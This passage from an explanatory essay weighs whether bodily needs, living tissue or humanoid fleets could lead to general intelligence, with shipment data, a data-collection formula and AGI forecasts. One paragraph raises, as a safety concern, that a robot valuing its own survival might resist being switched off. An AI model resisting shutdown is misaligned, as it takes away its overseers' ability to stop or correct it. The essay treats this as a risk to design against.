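At 60 degrees the limit is zero, and above 60 the motor has to cool. (The formula treats temperatures below 55 as 55 and those above 65 as 65.)

With a 3-kilogram load on its back, the real robot walked for about 7 minutes under a policy trained without the temperature term, until its front left knee overheated. Under a policy trained with the term, it walked for more than 26 minutes and stopped only because the battery ran out. In simulation, the robot trained with the term took quicker steps and adopted a posture it hadn't been taught, with its body higher and more tilted, so its motors could support the same weight with less effort.

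The two outdoor runs did not start at the same temperature, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference. With an ordinary thermometer, the robot therefore found its own solution to a threat, which is roughly what Man and Damasio expect a vulnerable body to make possible. The robot improved only at walking with a load. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) goes further and proposes using a machine's estimates of its internal state to guide its goals and how much it explores, as well as its reward, but it presents the biology only as inspiration.

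### From staying alive to general ability

In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025), Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, including Damasio, try to fill in the missing steps from survival to intelligence. Their argument depends on empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can affect what happens next. If its actions lead reliably to n different outcomes, its empowerment is log₂ n bits. A robot that can reach any of eight rooms has 3 bits. Once its battery is flat, every action has the same result, so its empowerment is zero.

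They reason that:

1. A mortal agent has to avoid conditions from which it can't recover.
2. Keeping many options open is good protection against dangers it can't foresee.
3. To keep its options open for long, it has to learn causes that still hold in new places, so it generalises.
4. Its options also depend on other agents, so it has reason to look after them.

The third step is plausible, but it applies to any agent with a long-term goal. In Ma and Narayanan's thought experiment, a program that has to earn money online monitors its bank balance, which can run out like a battery. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin mention a proposal that people also treat financial goals as set points. If a bank balance is enough, the need doesn't have to be bodily.

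Mortality itself seems to do little to help an agent learn. An animal that makes a fatal mistake learns nothing from it, though its species may learn over many generations, as natural selection favours those that avoid the danger. A fleet of robots can learn much faster, since one robot's fatal fall can help train the rest. Christov-Moore and colleagues define a mortal agent partly by the fact that nobody can reset it, yet resetting and copying a machine greatly helps learning.

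Some evidence suggests that bodily needs alone don't lead agents to care for others. *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues, 2025), which Damasio co-wrote, cites an experiment in which agents with such needs helped one another only when the designers had coupled their internal states. This matters for safety, since a robot that values its own survival might resist being switched off. Man and Damasio propose building in empathy by linking the robot's feelings to those of others, a remedy Science News calls a bit optimistic. Narrow needs look safer. For example, Qian and colleagues' temperature term gives a robot no reason to resist being switched off, because a motor that is off doesn't overheat.

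Kadambi and colleagues also argue that models of pictures and text need "internal embodiment", a lasting record of their own internal state. One of their examples is a picture that shows a person only as a few dots at the joints. People recognise the figure easily, but one model called it a constellation. Gemini 2.0 failed such tests. The later Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better, although a slight rotation could still cause errors. Kadambi and colleagues say nobody had yet given such models internal embodiment in the biological sense, so the improvement came from something else.

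Some people are born unable to feel pain because of a fault in a single gene. They often injure themselves badly, but their intelligence is typically normal. This suggests that sensing damage matters more for protecting the body than for learning to think. They still feel hunger and warmth, however, so their condition doesn't show that a mind could do without any bodily signals at all.

### Robots with living muscle and skin

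Engineers have built robots with living parts, mostly to make their movement softer or their surface more lifelike. Shoji Takeuchi's group at the University of Tokyo made the hand and the finger in this table. Michael Levin of Tufts University and his colleagues made the other two robots, which consist entirely of cells.

| Robot | Size | What the living part does | Endurance | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
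| Muscle-driven hand (2025) | 18 cm long | Bends the fingers, with about 8 millinewtons from each bundle of human muscle | Tires after about 10 minutes and recovers in an hour | Electrical pulses from outside |
| Finger with living skin (2022) | Like a human finger | Covers the finger and heals cuts with the help of a collagen sheet | Dries out in air | A motor bends the finger |
| Xenobots, from frog cells (2020) | Under 1 mm | Makes up the whole body, which crawls or swims | About a week without added food | None after assembly |
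| Anthrobots, from human windpipe cells (2023) | 0.03 to 0.5 mm | Makes up the whole body, which swims with tiny hairs | 45 to 60 days | None |

Eight millinewtons would lift about 0.8 grams, less than a typical paper clip. The hand also has to stay in liquid, which feeds the muscle and helps to support the fingers. Better connections between muscle and machine can increase the force. In 2025 Ritu Raman's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used artificial tendons made of tough gel to join lab-grown muscle to a small gripper. The gripper closed three times as fast as with muscle alone and with 30 times the force, and it lasted for 7,000 contractions. Living muscle can also work for months, as in an artificial fish that American researchers built with human heart cells in 2022, which swam for 108 days.

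The hand's muscles are motors made of cells. They tire, but no policy learns from their fatigue. The finger's skin can heal a cut, but it has no nerves, so the finger can't detect the cut. Figure's electronic fingertips provide far more information for learning.

Xenobots and anthrobots come closer to what Seth has in mind, because their cells do maintain themselves. The windpipe cells in anthrobots normally stay in one place, so it is surprising that they organise themselves into something that swims. Levin's collaborators have since added nerve cells to the frog constructs, and these cells formed networks and changed how the constructs moved. Seth takes the earlier creations as a hint of abilities hidden in living matter, but acknowledges that they have no direct connection to consciousness yet. Swimming is also very far from the cognitive tasks that define general intelligence.

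### What living tissue could add to learning

A policy learns from the signals it receives and the effects of its movements, so living muscle can affect learning only through these. If an electric motor and a temperature sensor produced the same signals and movements, the policy would learn the same things. The muscle-driven hand tires after 10 minutes and the A1's knee overheated after 7, and a robot could learn to pace itself from either.

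A defender of living bodies can answer that artificial parts don't produce the same signals. An animal's body has sensors almost everywhere, and its muscles grow with exercise, weaken with disuse and heal. A policy controlling such a body would have to keep adjusting to it, which might encourage continual learning. This is the strongest argument for living tissue, but a robot's body also changes as its joints wear and its batteries age, and engineers can add sensors without using living tissue. Healing would keep a robot in service for longer, but it wouldn't help the robot learn better from each hour of experience.

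If Seth is right, a robot with perfect battery and damage sensors would still feel nothing, and only a living machine could mind being hurt. That would be a strong moral reason not to build a living machine. It would be a reason to expect more intelligence from one only if feeling improved performance in a way that the sensors' signals alone could not.

Comparing three versions of one robot could distinguish between these possibilities. The first would learn only from rewards for its tasks, the second would also have needs based on battery, heat and damage sensors, and the third would get the same kinds of signal from living muscle. After the same amount of practice, all three would be tested on unfamiliar tasks. Engineers could build the first two now, but the third requires living muscle that can lift more than a paper clip and work outside a tank, which is not yet available.

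## How long each route would take

Robots with living muscle are still laboratory experiments, but factories already make ordinary humanoids by the thousand. How soon those humanoids could supply enough experience to train a general-purpose robot depends on how many there are, what they do and how much of that is useful for training.

### What 38,000 humanoids do all day

The market research firm Counterpoint Research counted more than 16,000 humanoids shipped worldwide between July and September 2026, and more than 38,000 in the first nine months of the year. The five largest makers, all Chinese, accounted for 85% of the third quarter's shipments. Modern Robotics' *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026) cautions that such counts often rely on the makers' own figures.

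Most of these robots do not do factory or household work. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) breaks down the 22,000 robots shipped in the first half of the year by use. The robot counts below are calculated from its percentages.

| Use, January to June 2026 | Share | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment, performance, data production and research | over 60% | over 13,000 |
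| Service and guidance, including shops | about 19% | about 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 13% | about 2,900 |
| Warehousing and logistics | 5% | about 1,100 |

So about 4,000 robots, or 18%, went to factories and warehouses. Some service robots are useful too, such as those from the Chinese company Galbot that work in pharmacies. According to Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026), theme parks, shops and public transport provided most of the growth in the third quarter, while factories and warehouses were still mainly running trials. AgiBot says it has more than 1,000 robots working in Chinese factories and expects to have nearly that many in one chain of amusement parks by the end of the year.

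ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) compares Counterpoint's count of 22,000 with 19,100 from another research firm and over 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese makers. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) also gives the 19,100 figure and puts more than 70% of those robots in "industrial and commercial" use. Counterpoint's figure of 18% may differ because the surveys define their categories differently. A robot that a shopping centre rents to dance at an opening could count as commercial in one survey and as entertainment in the other. Counterpoint's narrower categories are more useful for judging how many robots do physical work.

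However, a robot can produce useful training data without doing useful work. A robot in a data-collection centre makes nothing to sell, but in a single day it may fold towels, open fridges and pour water. Data from that day is more useful to a shared model than data from a year of waving at visitors.

### Collecting 100,000 years of experience

The time a fleet needs to collect a given amount of experience is

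T = H / (N × h × u)

Here H is the number of hours needed, N is the number of robots, h is the hours each works in a year, and u is the share of the data that is usable. Ken Goldberg's data gap gives a value for H: 100,000 years is about 877 million hours. A robot that works eight hours a day for 300 days a year gives h = 2,400. If all 38,000 robots shipped this year sent usable data to one model, the time would be

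877,000,000 / (38,000 × 2,400 × 1) ≈ 9.6 years

If only 5% of the data were usable, it would take about 190 years. The usable share is hard to estimate because it depends on the kind of data and who checks it. *Three Ways to Train Humanoids, and Why None Solve Execution Yet* (Sahota, 2026) reports that Micro1, a company that sells first-person video to robot makers, can use about 70% of its footage at first and 95% after people have reviewed it and given feedback. For data from robots that repeat the same greeting, the usable share could easily be below 5%.

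The same sum works for other sources of experience:

| Source | Time to reach 100,000 years |
|---|---|
| 38,000 humanoids, all data usable | 9.6 years |
| 38,000 humanoids, 5% usable | 192 years |
| AgiBot's shipments from January to September, all usable | 26 years |
| A million humanoids, all usable | 4.4 months |
| A million humanoids, 5% usable | 7.3 years |
| Recordings of people, at the rate of Figure's Index | 48 years |
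| Simulation, at the speed of Boston Dynamics' kicking practice | 274 years |

AgiBot's row matters because robot makers compete and have little reason to pool their data. The company shipped about 14,300 humanoids in those nine months, and many now belong to customers who may not want to share what the cameras record. The simulation row describes one training run, and a developer with more computers could go much faster. At NVIDIA's claimed rate of a "millennium within days", simulating 100,000 years would take roughly a year.

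Goldberg reports that Ambi Robotics' commercial sorting machines collected 22 years of data in four years, while handling more than 100 million packages. At that rate, collecting 100,000 years of data would take about 18,000 years.

None of these sums allows for growth. TechNode reports a forecast of 60,000 shipments in 2026 and 500,000 in 2030, which means growth of about 70% a year. If the working fleet grows that fast, the time becomes

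T = ln(1 + gT₀) / g

where T₀ is the answer for a fleet of fixed size and g is 0.53, the continuous rate that corresponds to 70% a year. The 9.6 years shrink to about three and a half, and the 192 years to just under nine. With fast growth, wasting 95% of the data delays the result by only about five years, because most of the experience comes from robots that nobody has built yet. Cumulative shipments would pass a million during 2030, although some of the early robots would have worn out by then.

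### Whether an hour of work equals an hour of reading

H is the weakest number in the calculation. Goldberg takes the figure of 100,000 years of reading and viewing from Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence, and the calculation above counts 24 hours for each day of those years. At eight hours a day, H would fall to 292 million hours and the first answer to about three years.

An hour of reading may also teach much more than an hour of robot work, because a textbook paragraph that takes a minute to read may give the result of an experiment that took weeks.

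People need far less than 877 million hours of experience. By 18, a person has been awake for roughly 100,000 hours and can do most household jobs or learn them quickly. Evolution gave that person a head start, but a model trained on text or video can give a robot one too. Koetsier's *Rhoda AI* reports the robot company Rhoda's claim that its methods, which include learning from internet video, cut the robot data it needed from more than 10,000 hours to between 8 and 10. If 10,000 jobs each required ten hours of data, 38,000 robots could collect it all in less than three hours.

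That would be enough to learn the jobs only if ten hours also taught the robot to do them reliably, which Rhoda's claim does not establish. Elon Musk's estimate for cars suggests that H might be too low. He thinks safe driving will require 10 billion miles, which would take over 300 million hours at 30 miles an hour. That single skill would use more than a third of Goldberg's total, and a dozen skills with accidents as rare and as serious would need several times the total.

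H could therefore be thousands of times too high if the robot only has to cope with ordinary days, or several times too low if it has to cope with an event that happens once in a million hours. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* estimates the cost instead, at about a billion dollars, which Figure and Tesla could potentially afford. It allows any interesting and varied data, including failures. Little data is public for now. Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything* puts the largest open collection of robot demonstrations at 3,500 hours, which the 38,000 humanoids could match in six minutes if they were all recording.

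### What slows each route apart from data

Pras Velagapudi, chief technology officer of the American company Agility Robotics, told Sahota that the constraint "hasn't been data volume" but reliability and safety standards. Agility's humanoids work in live warehouses, so Velagapudi has seen what stops customers from buying more. Arnaud Robert, president of Hexagon Robotics, gives a similar account in *1,000 humanoid robots. 1 factory* (Koetsier, 2026). Hexagon may eventually supply up to 1,000 robots to the German manufacturer Schaeffler, and it judges them mainly by how long each job takes and how often a person has to intervene.

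Interventions limit the size of a fleet in a simple way:

people needed = N × k × m / 60

Here k is how many times an hour each robot needs help and m is how many minutes the help takes each time. Ambi's machines drop a package a few times an hour. If a million household robots each needed two minutes of help three times an hour, 100,000 people would have to be on duty at any moment. Learning from the robots' attempts may need more people, because somebody has to mark the results and tidy up, as in AgiBot's phone-packing experiment. A vision model could do much of the marking, but somebody would still have to put the phones back.

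Hands are another limit, particularly their sense of touch. Sacra's *Industrializing Data for Physical AI* puts a set of cameras at about $12, while sensors for force and twisting often cost thousands of dollars each. Companies therefore collect a lot of video and very little touch data, though Rodney Brooks may be right that dexterity depends on touch. Bain's *Humanoid Robots* (2026) lists power supplies and sensor density as the main hardware bottlenecks. The assumption of eight working hours a day is generous, because a robot may have to recharge every few hours.

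The price of the rest of the robot is less of a problem. A million Unitree G1s would cost $13.5 billion at the list price of $13,500 each, a small part of what the largest technology companies spend on data centres in a year. Good hands would add a lot to the cost.

Safety is harder to speed up with money. A robot arm or a robot on wheels usually stops safely when someone cuts its power, but a robot on two legs falls over, possibly onto a child. A maker has to show that this will very rarely happen, and testing for rare accidents takes many robots, a long time or both. Robots and their parts could also become harder to get. China makes nearly all humanoids, and from 29 December 2026 it will require export licences for large legged robots, robot joints and robot software. Investment in the sector there fell from 35.4 billion yuan in June to 8.7 billion in October, according to Modern Robotics.

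Recordings of people avoid almost all of these delays, since people already have hands and rarely fall over. YouTube alone holds about 35,000 years of video. This route is slow because it is hard to extract precise finger movements from images, and Goldberg doesn't expect anyone to manage it in the foreseeable future. Poor footage can also be useless, and Cosima du Pasquier, a robotics researcher at Stanford University, told Sahota that a company could pay hundreds of thousands of dollars for data before realising this. Recording gloves avoid some of these problems, but somebody has to buy and wear each one.

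Simulation can produce large amounts of robot experience easily, but little of it is realistic, especially for hands. Goldberg points out that an error of less than a millimetre can make the difference between a robot carrying a glass of water and dropping it. Faster computers don't solve this problem, so how long this route takes depends on a scientific advance, and nobody can predict when that will come.

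The formula doesn't apply to living neurons because hours of experience in separate cultures can't be added together. Cultures are short-lived and their skills can't be copied, so each of a million cultures would have to learn from scratch. This route needs longer-lived tissue, a faster connection and some way of copying skills. Longer-lived tissue would also make the ethical questions more pressing. The published results show no trend that could be used to estimate a date.

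### Makers' targets and what happened to them

Forecasts about robots mix the question of how many will exist with the question of what they will be able to do. Chinese makers have a good record on numbers. Humanoid Intel, an anonymous tracker and a weak source, listed a target of at least 10,000 AgiBot humanoids by the end of 2026, and the company was well past that by September, according to Counterpoint. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the bank Morgan Stanley expected Chinese sales of around 28,000 for the whole year, and the five leading Chinese makers had beaten that after nine months.

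American makers have done much worse. Musk said in March 2025 that Tesla hoped to build about 5,000 Optimus robots that year. The research firm Omdia estimates that Tesla shipped a few hundred at most, according to Fortune. Humanoid Intel puts Tesla's target for the end of 2026 at 50,000, but HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* now lists Optimus as shipping in 2027.

Forecasters have been too optimistic about the usefulness of both countries' robots. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* forecast that logistics, manufacturing and car making would account for 72% of the robots installed in 2027. Manufacturing and warehousing made up 18% in the first half of 2026, a share that would have to quadruple to meet the forecast. By August the firm had a much longer timeline, expecting service and industrial uses to overtake performance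 and research "over the next five years". IDC (2026), a rival firm, found that performances, education, data collection and guided tours made up more than 85% of deployments in 2025. It expects shipments of more than 510,000 robots in 2030.

According to The Robot Report, Musk and Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, expect humanoids to be able to perform surgery, replace factory workers or serve as butlers within a few years. Goldberg accepts that general-purpose robots will come but gives no date. Brooks expects that in about fifteen years many specialised machines will be called "humanoids" and today's designs will be long gone. These forecasts are hard to score because none includes a test, such as loading any dishwasher in any home 99 times out of 100.

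### Forecasts of general intelligence

Forecasts for AI without a body, by contrast, have usually underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. People with excellent records at forecasting world events underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, as what they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months.

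In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its predicted dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows things down. They define this as an AI so good at AI research that a company would rather keep it and dismiss all its human researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

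According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), Demis Hassabis said in October that AGI was two to three years away. The news site Digg reported in November that his DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg provisionally put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%. Legg uses the term for an AI that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people typically can.

LEAP, a panel of experts and successful forecasters, is far more cautious. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, it defines AGI as AI that outdoes the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The panel's median date for AGI is 2050.

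| Forecaster | Made | Forecast | Does it include physical skill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk and Huang | 2025 | Humanoid surgeons, factory workers or butlers within a few years | Yes |
| Goldberg | August 2025 | General-purpose robots eventually | Yes |
| Brooks | September 2025 | Specialised machines replace today's humanoids by about 2040 | Yes |
| LEAP panel | April to May 2026 | AGI by 2050 (median) | No |
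| Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI in 2028 or 2029 | No, as he defines AGI by cognitive abilities |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | No |
| Legg | November 2026 | Minimal AGI before 2028 (65%) | No |

None of the four forecasts of AI's general or research ability includes the dishwasher task, so a robot that still dropped plates in 2030 would not prove any of them wrong. The forecasts differ by more than twenty years, partly because LEAP's definition requires AI to be affordable as well as expert, and partly because LEAP finished its survey in May, before the year's most surprising results. Todd's comparison is a reason to expect the LEAP panel's date to move earlier. It is a weaker reason to trust 2027, because a group that has just changed its forecast substantially in three months could do so again.

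### Which would come first

Lifland and colleagues base their new dates on an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates that Anthropic is now making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. AI research happens almost entirely on computers and its results are often easy to measure, so AI could automate it without controlling a body.

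If that happens, robotics could be one of the first subjects the automated researchers turn to, and they could work on nearly every term in the fleet formula. Better learning methods would reduce H, as they already have at Generalist and AgiBot. Automatic checking would raise u by recovering data that people now discard. Cutting H by 90% would shorten the 9.6 years to about one without adding robots. There are already small signs of this. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote programs that controlled a two-armed robot well, and the best score on Anthropic's simulated robot tasks more than doubled between two versions of a model built for office work.

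N is the term they could change least by thinking. Somebody has to make the motors, build the factories and wait to see whether a finger joint survives a million bends. If p is the share of development time that consists of thinking and programming, and AI makes that part s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / [(1 − p) + p / s]

Suppose a new robot hand takes a year to develop, half of it design and software and half building and testing. If AI does the design and software ten times as fast, development takes 6.6 months, and even infinitely fast AI could not get it below six. If building and testing are only a fifth of the work, the tenfold speedup in the rest makes development 3.6 times as fast.

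These factors give a rough idea of the delay between the two kinds of AI. In 2025, Benjie Holson estimated that home robots would take 15 years, which already looks too long. Taken at face value, his estimate would shrink to about eight years if half the work were physical and to about four if a fifth were. If automated research began in 2027, capable home robots would follow in the first half of the 2030s, several years after AI had passed most cognitive tests of general intelligence.

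The physical share might shrink. Automated researchers could run a thousand tests at once, choose them better and replace some with improved simulation. Very profitable AI would also attract investment in robot factories, and car makers already know how to build complicated machines by the million. HumanoidMegaHub reports that Tesla is converting part of its Fremont, California, capacity to make its Optimus robot. Until the robots arrived, an AI could direct people through headsets and learn from the recordings how the work is done.

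Robots might still have to come first. If AI research turns out to need judgement that comes only from dealing with the physical world, automating it could stall until robots provide that experience. The best models showed poor judgement in Epoch AI's office work, which gives this some support, but the same models have improved quickly without bodies. Shortages of computing power could also slow automated research before it reached robotics.

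Faster research would help some routes much more than others. Simulation would gain most, since nearly all the work is mathematics and software, apart from measurements on real objects. Recordings would gain from better ways to extract movements from them. Robot bodies would gain less, and living tissue probably least, because brain organoids take months to mature and faster thinking would not shorten that time.
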